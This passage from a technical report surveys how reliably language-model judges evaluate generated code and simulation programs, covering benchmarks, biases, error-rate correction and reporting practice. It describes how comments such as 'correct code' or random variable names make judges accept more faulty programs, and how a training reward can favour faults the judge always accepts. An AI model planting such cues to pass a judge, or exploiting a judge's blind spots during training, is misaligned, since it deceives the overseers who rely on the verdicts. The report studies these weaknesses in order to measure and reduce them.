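The first judge's task most resembles scoring a program against its description, because it has to give one verdict on the whole program. It did only a little better than chance. It let 196 wrong answers through, while accepting the same total number of answers at random would have let through about 246. Seeing the question probably helps because the judge can follow one change through the code instead of having to imagine every change someone might make. The second judge also did better when it set its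 own pass mark. It then accepted slightly fewer answers than Vouch, and 0.6 per cent of those it accepted were wrong.

The third judge could have run the same kinds of test as Vouch, but it ran the program for only 41.8 per cent of the answers and judged the rest by reading. Sonnet, with the same tool, ran the program for 11 of 50 answers. If a judge is meant to test programs, the test should therefore be a fixed step rather than an optional one, as the automatic checks are in the PETSc framework.

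Sonnet's result without the tool is the best evidence in favour of judges. Sonnet accepted 94.1 per cent of the 101 answers, and none of the answers it accepted was wrong, while Vouch accepted only 84.2 per cent. But the sample contained at most four wrong answers, and a judge that misses a third of all wrong answers would still catch all four about one time in five. A strong judge may therefore be as safe as Vouch or much less safe.

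Vouch rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1 per cent. Most of these came from programs that couldn't reproduce the recorded history exactly. Another 71 were rejected because Vouch stores a failed test and keeps rejecting similar answers from the same program.

Vouch was no help after a change of rules. When the researchers added one worker to a team, 47 per cent of the programs' answers were wrong, and Vouch rejected every answer, right or wrong. A simpler method worked better. Haiku worked out its own answer from the description and the records, without the program, and the researchers accepted the program's answer only if the two agreed. This method kept answers to nearly half of the questions, and all of them were correct.

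The benchmark suits Vouch in other ways. Vouch's developers wrote a test for each kind of change in the questions, and the routing test depends on a list of random numbers that a real business wouldn't have. Nearly all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from one of the three platforms. On another, the programs had no errors for either method to catch.

### Finding a fault and knowing whether it matters

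A fault in a simulator doesn't always make its answer wrong. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when it does. The researchers asked 13 recent GPT, Grok and Gemini models to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models. Each model could read a specification of the system, a simulator's code and its predictions. The researchers had changed one calculation in the simulator so that it no longer followed the specification, without telling the models.

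Each fault appears in a pair of problems with different workloads. The faulty simulator recommends the same design for both, but that design is right for only one. A model that always follows the simulator therefore scores 50 per cent.

In one pair, one design spreads requests over several processors after the first stage of processing, and the other keeps each request where it is. All transfers from a processor should share one network connection, but the faulty simulator gives every pair of processors its own, so spreading requests out looks faster than it is. The table shows the time, in seconds, within which 95 per cent of requests finish.

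| Workload | Spread out, faulty simulator | Spread out, correct simulator | Kept in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.83 | 3.03 | 3.47 |
| Second | 1.65 | 2.06 | 1.82 |

Spreading out is still the best choice for the first workload but not for the second. GPT-6.1 Sol found the fault on the first workload, estimated the corrected time at about 3.03 seconds and rightly kept the recommendation. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same fault but assumed the delays would be severe and wrongly switched designs. On the second workload, Gemini did estimate the corrected time, at about 2.02 seconds, and chose correctly.

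GPT-6 Astra got 95 per cent of the problems right and GPT-6.1 Sol 86 per cent. The other 11 models scored between 49 and 67 per cent. About a quarter of the responses that identified the simulator's fault still chose the wrong design. With the correct simulator, ten of those 11 models scored at least 97 per cent. The exception, Grok 4.7, made 18 wrong choices in 174 attempts. Each time, it questioned the measured costs and abandoned a sound recommendation.

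Telling the model to check the code against the specification had mixed effects. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the fault in 166 of 174 attempts, up from 112. It overturned more bad recommendations and chose the right design for 59 of those 87 problems, up from 34. But it also abandoned 27 of the 87 good recommendations, up from 11. Jin and Chen found a similar problem with ordinary code: asking judges for explanations and fixes often led them to reject correct programs.

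Telling models to compare the fault's effect on each design before deciding looks more promising. When Hwang and colleagues tried this in two smaller tests, the number of pairs with both answers right rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in the first and from 30 to 37 in the second. A judge of simulation programs could similarly estimate how much a fault changes the result the user cares about. For example, a small error in a parked car's position may not affect a braking test unless the car hides the pedestrian.

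The *SIRIS* problems cover only one kind of simulator and seven faults, and the models had to choose a design rather than score a program. Still, all the faults depart from a written specification, so finding them is close to what a judge has to do.

### Wrong verdicts on ordinary code

The most detailed account of judges' errors covers ordinary code and older models. In it, Crupi and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with test results. The table shows the error rates of GPT-4-turbo, their best judge.

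| Language | Wrong functions accepted | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 50% | 28% |
| Python | 35% | 54% |

The researchers examined a sample of errors from all eight judges. In 37 per cent of the false acceptances, the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as the absence of a check that the description asked for. In 32 per cent it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27 per cent the description was ambiguous. The most common reason for a false rejection, at 33 per cent, was that the judge invented a fault. It objected to statements that weren't in the code, or reported features as missing when they were there. In another 19 per cent, it misread the code.

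Crupi and colleagues also planted faults in 332 functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had both correctly accepted. The two judges rejected at least 88 per cent of the faulty versions, although GPT-4-turbo's results in the table are poor. One explanation is that the original functions were easy to judge, since both models had already judged them correctly. Planted faults may also be more obvious than the mistakes models make when they write code.

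The judges may also have rejected some faulty versions without finding the fault. The researchers rewrote the same functions without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or swapping two independent lines. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21 per cent of the rewritten Java functions and 36 per cent of the Python ones, though it had accepted all the originals. A user who plants faults to test a judge should therefore check that it objects to the planted fault, and include some programs with mistakes that a model made.

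Newer judges do better, but still make many mistakes. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, picking the correct answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models that reason at length before answering generally did much better than those that don't, most of which scored below 60 per cent. Changing the order of the two answers shifted some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

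Scoring each solution separately made it harder for judges to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. When ten judges scored solutions from 1 to 5, they gave the correct and the wrong solution the same score in 37 to 60 per cent of pairs. This matters for simulations because a user usually has one program and nothing to compare it with.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90 per cent of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73 per cent of pairs it had written itself. The average across 12 judges fell similarly, from 79 to 62 per cent, so the mistakes in Gemini's code were probably harder for any judge to find. An error rate measured on one model's code may therefore be too low for code from a better model.

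### Judging the output without the code

One reason judges accept incorrect code is that reading it can bias them towards what the program does rather than what it should do. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example in which a program must name the winner of a coin game. For one input, the description implies that Alice wins, but the program outputs Bob. A model that read both the description and the code worked through this input, concluded that Bob should win, and accepted the program.

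One proposed alternative is to have a model judge the program's outputs without access to its code. The model first writes test inputs based on the description, and software runs the program on them. For each input, the model is then given only the description, the input and the program's output, and judges whether the output is right. The program passes if the model judges a large enough share of the outputs to be right.

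With a pass mark of 80 per cent, this method worked better than reading the code in all six comparisons, across three mid-sized open models and two collections of programs. For Olmo 3.1 on the harder collection, the correlation between verdicts and the truth rose from 0.33 to 0.43. The method also gave more consistent verdicts on wrong programs across repeated runs.

Tambon and Papadakis's method still misses other errors. It discards any input that crashes the program, because the input itself might be invalid. One faulty program crashed whenever its first number was larger than its second, so the model received only the cases that worked and accepted the program. The method also can't reveal a fault that none of the inputs triggers.

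For a simulation, the equivalent would be to show the judge the description and part of a trace. A trace of the pedestrian program would show that the pedestrian starts when the car is less than 10 m away, regardless of what the code appears to do.

### Comments, names and length

Judges can also change their verdict because of details that don't affect what the program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong programs in five languages. They removed all the original comments, then made one superficial change at a time. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of their judges accepted.

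| Change to the code | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| A comment saying "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| A comment implying an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| A comment implying a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
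| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| One function that the program never uses | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

Most of the larger effects move both columns in the same direction, much as lowering or raising the pass mark would. The words "correct code" led both judges to accept more correct programs, but also many more wrong ones. Random names had a similar effect, although they make code harder for people to read.

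Length had a clear effect only when the researchers added a lot of unused code. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53 per cent of the wrong Python programs, up from 37 per cent. Asking this model to write test cases before judging reduced some of the effects, but it also made the model reject more correct programs, even when the code had no misleading features.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no similar test on simulation code. In simulation code, a comment that repeats the description could mislead the judge. If a model writes `# pedestrian steps out at 15 m` above a line that sets the distance to 10, the judge may accept the code because the comment matches the description.

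Jiang and colleagues found that removing every comment lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges by about one percentage point, perhaps because accurate comments help a judge follow the code. A user can run the judge on each program both with and without its comments, and look closely at any program whose verdict changes.

Cues elsewhere in the prompt also affect a judge's accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only how the prompt presented the code, for example by adding remarks about authority or irrelevant distractions. The judge had to choose the better of two candidates. When the candidates were unit tests, a distraction cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77 to 63 per cent. Other cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right candidate and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. The instructions to a simulation judge should therefore leave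 out who or what wrote the program and whether it is a revised version.

### Judges and their own family

Many people use models from the same company to write a program and to judge it. The judge may then be too lenient, but the evidence that this happens with code is weak. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java functions slightly more than those of other models, but the difference was negligible by their measure of effect size.

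They report a much larger bias against code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47 per cent of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct, compared with 28 per cent of all correct Java functions. But the human-written set has a solution to every task, while the models' correct solutions probably come more often from the easier tasks. Part of the gap may therefore be due to harder code rather than human style.

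The evidence that judges favor their own model family is clearer for ordinary text. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the judges Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family.

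The *CAREBench* figure accounts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's answers are. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that simply comparing scores can confuse bias with quality, because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right. With code, tests can determine which programs are correct, so a user can check whether the judge accepts more incorrect programs from its own family than from others.

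Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but the quality of the judge can matter more. In the Vouch comparison, Haiku judged programs written by Claude models, so leniency towards its own family could explain some of its errors. But Jev, a model from another company that returns only a probability, had a higher error rate. At the same coverage as Vouch, 2.3 per cent of the answers Jev accepted were wrong, about twice Haiku's rate.

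### Reading, calculating and changing an input

The errors in these studies differ in what it takes to detect them, and so do the objections a judge invents. Someone has to check those objections before changing the program.

| What it takes | Errors a judge may miss | Objections a judge may invent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The program never sets the weather | A complaint about a line that isn't in the program, or a requirement that isn't in the description |
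| Calculating | A LAMMPS speed of 2000 that should be 20 | A claim that a small fault changes the result |
| Changing an input | `CAR_SPEED` has no effect; the loan program ignores each applicant's time | A claim that a setting has no effect when it does |

A judge is best at reading, provided that it has the right page of the manual. If it quotes the code and the description to support each objection, software can check that both quotations exist. This wouldn't prove that the objection is right, but it would expose some of the invented errors that Crupi and colleagues found.

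Relying on a judge's impression is riskier when the verdict depends on a calculation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same network fault, and the one that estimated the fault's size made the right choice. A prompt can ask for the calculation, with units, in such cases. Where possible, software should do the arithmetic or a simulator run should produce the number.

Searching the code is enough to find the unused `CAR_SPEED`. But a longer program may pass a value through several functions before dropping it, so changing the value is a more reliable test. A script can change the named settings one at a time, rerun the program after each change, and compare the traces.

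The original run and the new one should differ only in the setting that was changed. Even with a fixed random seed, a change such as adding a second pedestrian could shift every later random draw, so the new run might also have different weather and a different street. Vouch avoids this by tying each random number to a particular case and step. In Scenic, the user can fix the weather and the starting positions for the test.

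The user should also decide in advance what the new output ought to be. If the program used half of `CAR_SPEED`, changing the setting from 10 to 20 would still change the car's speed, so the program would pass a test that checked only for a change. Requiring the car to reach about 20 m/s would catch the error.

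## Checking a judge against experts and test results

To measure how often a particular judge makes each kind of error, a user needs a set of programs whose correct verdicts are already known.

### Building the test set

The most useful programs are those the generating model wrote from descriptions like the user's own. The user can run them, apply rules to their traces and ask an expert to decide the cases the rules can't. These programs may contain few faults of some kinds, so the user should also add some deliberately, such as a missing component, a wrong number, a wrong unit, a wrong default or a setting that does nothing.

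False acceptances and false rejections need separate counts. On SimBench, where few programs passed, a judge that rejected everything would be right 95 per cent of the time. It also helps to count each kind of fault separately. A judge that catches 19 of 20 missing components but only 5 of 20 unused settings catches 60 per cent of the faults overall, and that figure would change with a different mix of faults.

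The user should hold back part of the set while adjusting the prompt, and use only that part for the final count. Otherwise the prompt may work well just because the user fitted it to those programs. All versions of one program should go in the same part, because a good result on one copy of the pedestrian program is weak evidence if the user tuned the prompt on another copy.

In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) held back cases in this way to test a judge of ordinary code. They tuned the prompt on records of whether developers had accepted, edited or rejected 10,000 code completions. Three people then scored 450 other completions from 0 to 10. The scores from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the three people's scores. The judge was more than two points off in 50 cases, and its score was too high in 31 of those. Nineteen of the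 31 completions looked plausible but had subtle logical errors, such as an off-by-one boundary. Someone testing a judge could plant more errors like these in the test cases.

### Single programs and whole models

A test should also match what the user wants the judge to do. Bauerfeind and colleagues' study of Scenic programs shows why, although it tested automatic measures rather than a language model judge. For each of 30 descriptions, 11 researchers saw the reference program and its simulation, then rated the generated programs that produced a simulation. The table shows how well each measure correlated with their ratings.

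| Measure | Averages for five models | Single programs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| CrystalBLEU (BLEU without the most common word sequences) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| ChrF (overlap of short character sequences) | 0.81 | 0.34 |

ChrF, the best measure for single programs, accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the ratings (0.34²). Averaging over 30 programs cancels out much of the error in individual scores. The single-program figures also seem to cover only the 90 programs that produced a simulation, so they leave out the easy distinction between programs that run and programs that don't.

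The averages are weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.85 suggests, because they cover only five models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.99. When Bauerfeind and colleagues ranked models by edit similarity and compilation together, a small Qwen model ranked above Claude Sonnet 4, although the researchers had preferred Claude. They recommend using such measures only to narrow the candidates before people evaluate them. SimBench's correlation of 0.69 also compares model averages, so it has the same limits.

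In *DevBench*, by contrast, the judge agreed well with people on single completions but ranked Mistral Medium 3.5 first of nine models, while it came sixth on the tests. The judge gave Mistral's C# completions an average of 9.26 out of 10, but their pass rate was zero. That failure may have a simple cause, such as formatting, but Mistral would still rank only fourth on the tests if C# were excluded. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between judge scores and test results, calculated from the published averages, is just 0.45.

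This is probably because the judge's criteria were relevance and helpfulness, while the tests measured whether the code worked. A judge's agreement with experts supports its use only for the question the experts answered.

### A judge of formal specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for a recent model. In its task, models turn programming-contest problems into formal specifications for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. A specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. Judging a specification, like judging simulation code, means comparing formal text with a plain-language description.

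The correct verdicts came from tests, with more than 200 per problem on average. Some were the contest's official tests, and others came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break each other's solutions. A specification counted as good if it accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejected every invalid input and wrong output. Without the cases that had to be rejected, many bad specifications would have counted as good, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have succeeded on 77 per cent of the problems instead of 58 per cent.

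Some of the faults resemble those in simulation programs. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification checks only that the numbers aren't both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Another specification defines a function for comparing rectangles but never uses it, much like `CAR_SPEED`.

GPT-5.3-Codex then judged the 527 of its own specifications that compiled.

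| Judge's verdict | Good specifications (336) | Bad specifications (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 310 | 49 |
| Reject | 26 | 142 |

The judge rejected 7.7 per cent of the good specifications and accepted 25.7 per cent of the bad ones (95 per cent interval roughly 20 to 32). Of the 359 specifications it accepted, 86 per cent were good.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 programs, that last figure depends on how many good items there were to begin with. Let *g* be the share of all items that are good, *t* the share of good items that the judge accepts (0.923 here) and *f* the share of bad items that it accepts (0.257). Then:

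share of accepted items that are good = *g* × *t* ÷ (*g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

In this experiment, *g* was 64 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the items were good, 61 per cent of the items the same judge accepted would be good. At SimBench's pass rate, that share would be 17 per cent.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

The two error rates can also help estimate how many programs in a new batch are correct. The judge accepts some correct programs and some faulty ones, so its acceptance rate *a* is:

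*a* = *g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

Solving for *g* gives:

*g* = (*a* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges and adds a confidence interval.

Suppose a judge with the error rates from *Verus-SpecGym* accepts 100 of 200 new simulation programs. The estimated share of correct programs is (0.5 − 0.257) ÷ (0.923 − 0.257), or 0.365, which is 73 programs instead of 100. About 67 of these would be among the 100 accepted programs, but the user can't identify them from the formula.

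The estimate is uncertain because the batch is small and because the error rates are themselves estimates. If *n* is the size of the batch, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and faulty items used to measure the error rates, the standard error is approximately:

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *g*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *g*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

For the 200 programs, this gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Even with an unlimited batch, the margin would be about 6 points. This judge makes more errors on faulty programs than on correct ones, so Lee and colleagues' rule for reducing the margin is to label nearly twice as many faulty programs as correct ones.

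Experts could instead check a random sample of the new batch and ignore the judge. Checking 527 programs from a very large batch would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, smaller than the corrected judge's margin with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at recognising correct and faulty items must be right at least 85 per cent of the time to beat such a sample, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

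The correction makes more sense when the same set of labels is used for many batches or for one very large batch. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

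### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new programs as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the share of correct programs can change, but both the correct and the faulty programs must be about as hard to recognise as before. If the new faults are subtler and the judge accepts 40 per cent of them instead of 26, the estimated share of correct programs among the 200 falls from 37 to 19 per cent.

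Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on exam questions. The quantity *t* − *f* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers, it was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. For mathematics, the values were 0.67 and 0.64. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

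The same could easily happen with code, since the judges that Jiang and colleagues tested were also more accurate on some models' programs than on others'. A user who switches to a new generator should therefore label some of its programs before relying on the old error rates.

The error rates must also describe the same kind of item as the acceptance rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out for judges of customer-transaction agents. A miss rate per fault differs from a false acceptance rate per program because a program can contain several faults. If a judge has a 26 per cent chance of missing each fault, independently of the others, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of missing all three faults in the pedestrian program.

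The formula also can't correct for a judge that accepts every program in a batch. The batch could contain no faulty programs or many, and only independent checks can narrow the range. If the acceptance rate is below *f*, the formula gives a negative estimate, which usually means that the error rates don't fit the batch or that the batch is too small.

### How far experts agree

Experts disagree too, so a judge can differ from one expert without being wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, had two people score 150 generated functions in ordinary programming languages. The two people's scores correlated at 0.80. The scores from the best judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, correlated at 0.69 with their average, and those from METEOR, a text-overlap measure, correlated at 0.66.

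Wang and colleagues describe this as close to human performance, which somewhat overstates the result. A third person who agreed with each of the other two as well as they agree with each other would have a correlation of about 0.84 with their average. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Agreement on simulations may be lower. Bauerfeind and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, which measures how consistent a whole panel's ratings are. If they calculated it across the 11 researchers, the ratings of two typical panel members had a correlation of only about 0.4. Just five of the 11 had used Scenic before. The panel's average rating is a reasonable standard for checking a judge, but a single member's rating would be a poor one.

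Reference programs aren't perfect either. The researchers scored them 94 out of 100 on average, and one generated simulation followed its description better than the reference program did.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make expert ratings more consistent. Two or three experts rate a first group of items together and write down the rules they used. They then rate further groups separately, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and update the rules. Once Krippendorff's alpha has stayed above 0.8 for two or three groups, one expert can continue alone. The user can then put the same rules in the judge's prompt, for example whether "wet road" includes grip.

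### What a study should report

The guidelines by Baltes and 21 colleagues distinguish requirements from recommendations. They require any study that replaces human raters with a model to explain whether and how the replacement is justified. The study must also define what the ratings measure, report the model's version and settings, discuss its own limitations, and share any questionnaire or scale the researchers designed.

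Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts against those of experts is recommended but not required. The same is true of writing the criteria with people, comparing the judge with an open model and repeating the experiment. Agreement among several models isn't a substitute for the expert check. Baltes and colleagues see no compelling evidence so far that language models can reliably judge most of the important properties of software.

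They give no fixed sample size, but note that related fields often use 100 comparisons without justifying the number. If 50 of those comparisons involved faulty programs and the judge accepted 26 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. A report on a simulation judge should therefore give the counts behind each error rate, the number of faults planted, and the model that wrote the programs.

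### Which uses a judge is accurate enough for

A judge can give many wrong verdicts and still rank generators correctly, provided that its error rates are similar for each generator. Suppose generator A writes correct programs 50 per cent of the time and generator B 45 per cent. The judge accepts 92 per cent of the correct programs from both, but 26 per cent of A's faulty programs and 40 per cent of B's. It then accepts 59 per cent of A's programs and 63 per cent of B's, so it ranks the worse generator first. The only way to rule out this kind of error is to label some programs from each generator.

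A judge like the one in *Verus-SpecGym* is best suited to screening drafts. Given 100 drafts, 30 of them correct, it would pass about 46 to an expert, including 28 of the correct ones. The expert would have less than half as many drafts to read, but the judge would have rejected two correct ones. A judge can also help choose among several attempts at the same task. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a good specification on about 57 per cent of single attempts, but at least one of three attempts was good for 76 per cent of the problems.

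*Accepting one program* without further checks requires a much lower false acceptance rate. If half of all programs are correct and the user wants 95 per cent of accepted programs to be correct, the judge can accept no more than about 5 per cent of the faulty ones. If only 30 per cent are correct, the limit is 2 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a judge meets the first limit, it would have to reject every one of about 60 faulty programs, and for the second, about 140. Few users will have that many, so it is more practical to supplement the judge by running the program and checking its trace.

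*Serving as a training reward* is the most demanding use. The judge's verdicts determine which programs a model learns to write, so training changes the mix of faults. If a judge accepts 92 per cent of correct programs but always accepts programs with one particular fault, such as an unused setting, then programs with that fault earn more reward on average than correct ones. Training can then make the fault more common, even if it was rare when the user measured the error rates. A low average false acceptance rate is therefore not enough. The reward should also depend on checks that run the program, and experts should keep labelling new samples during training.
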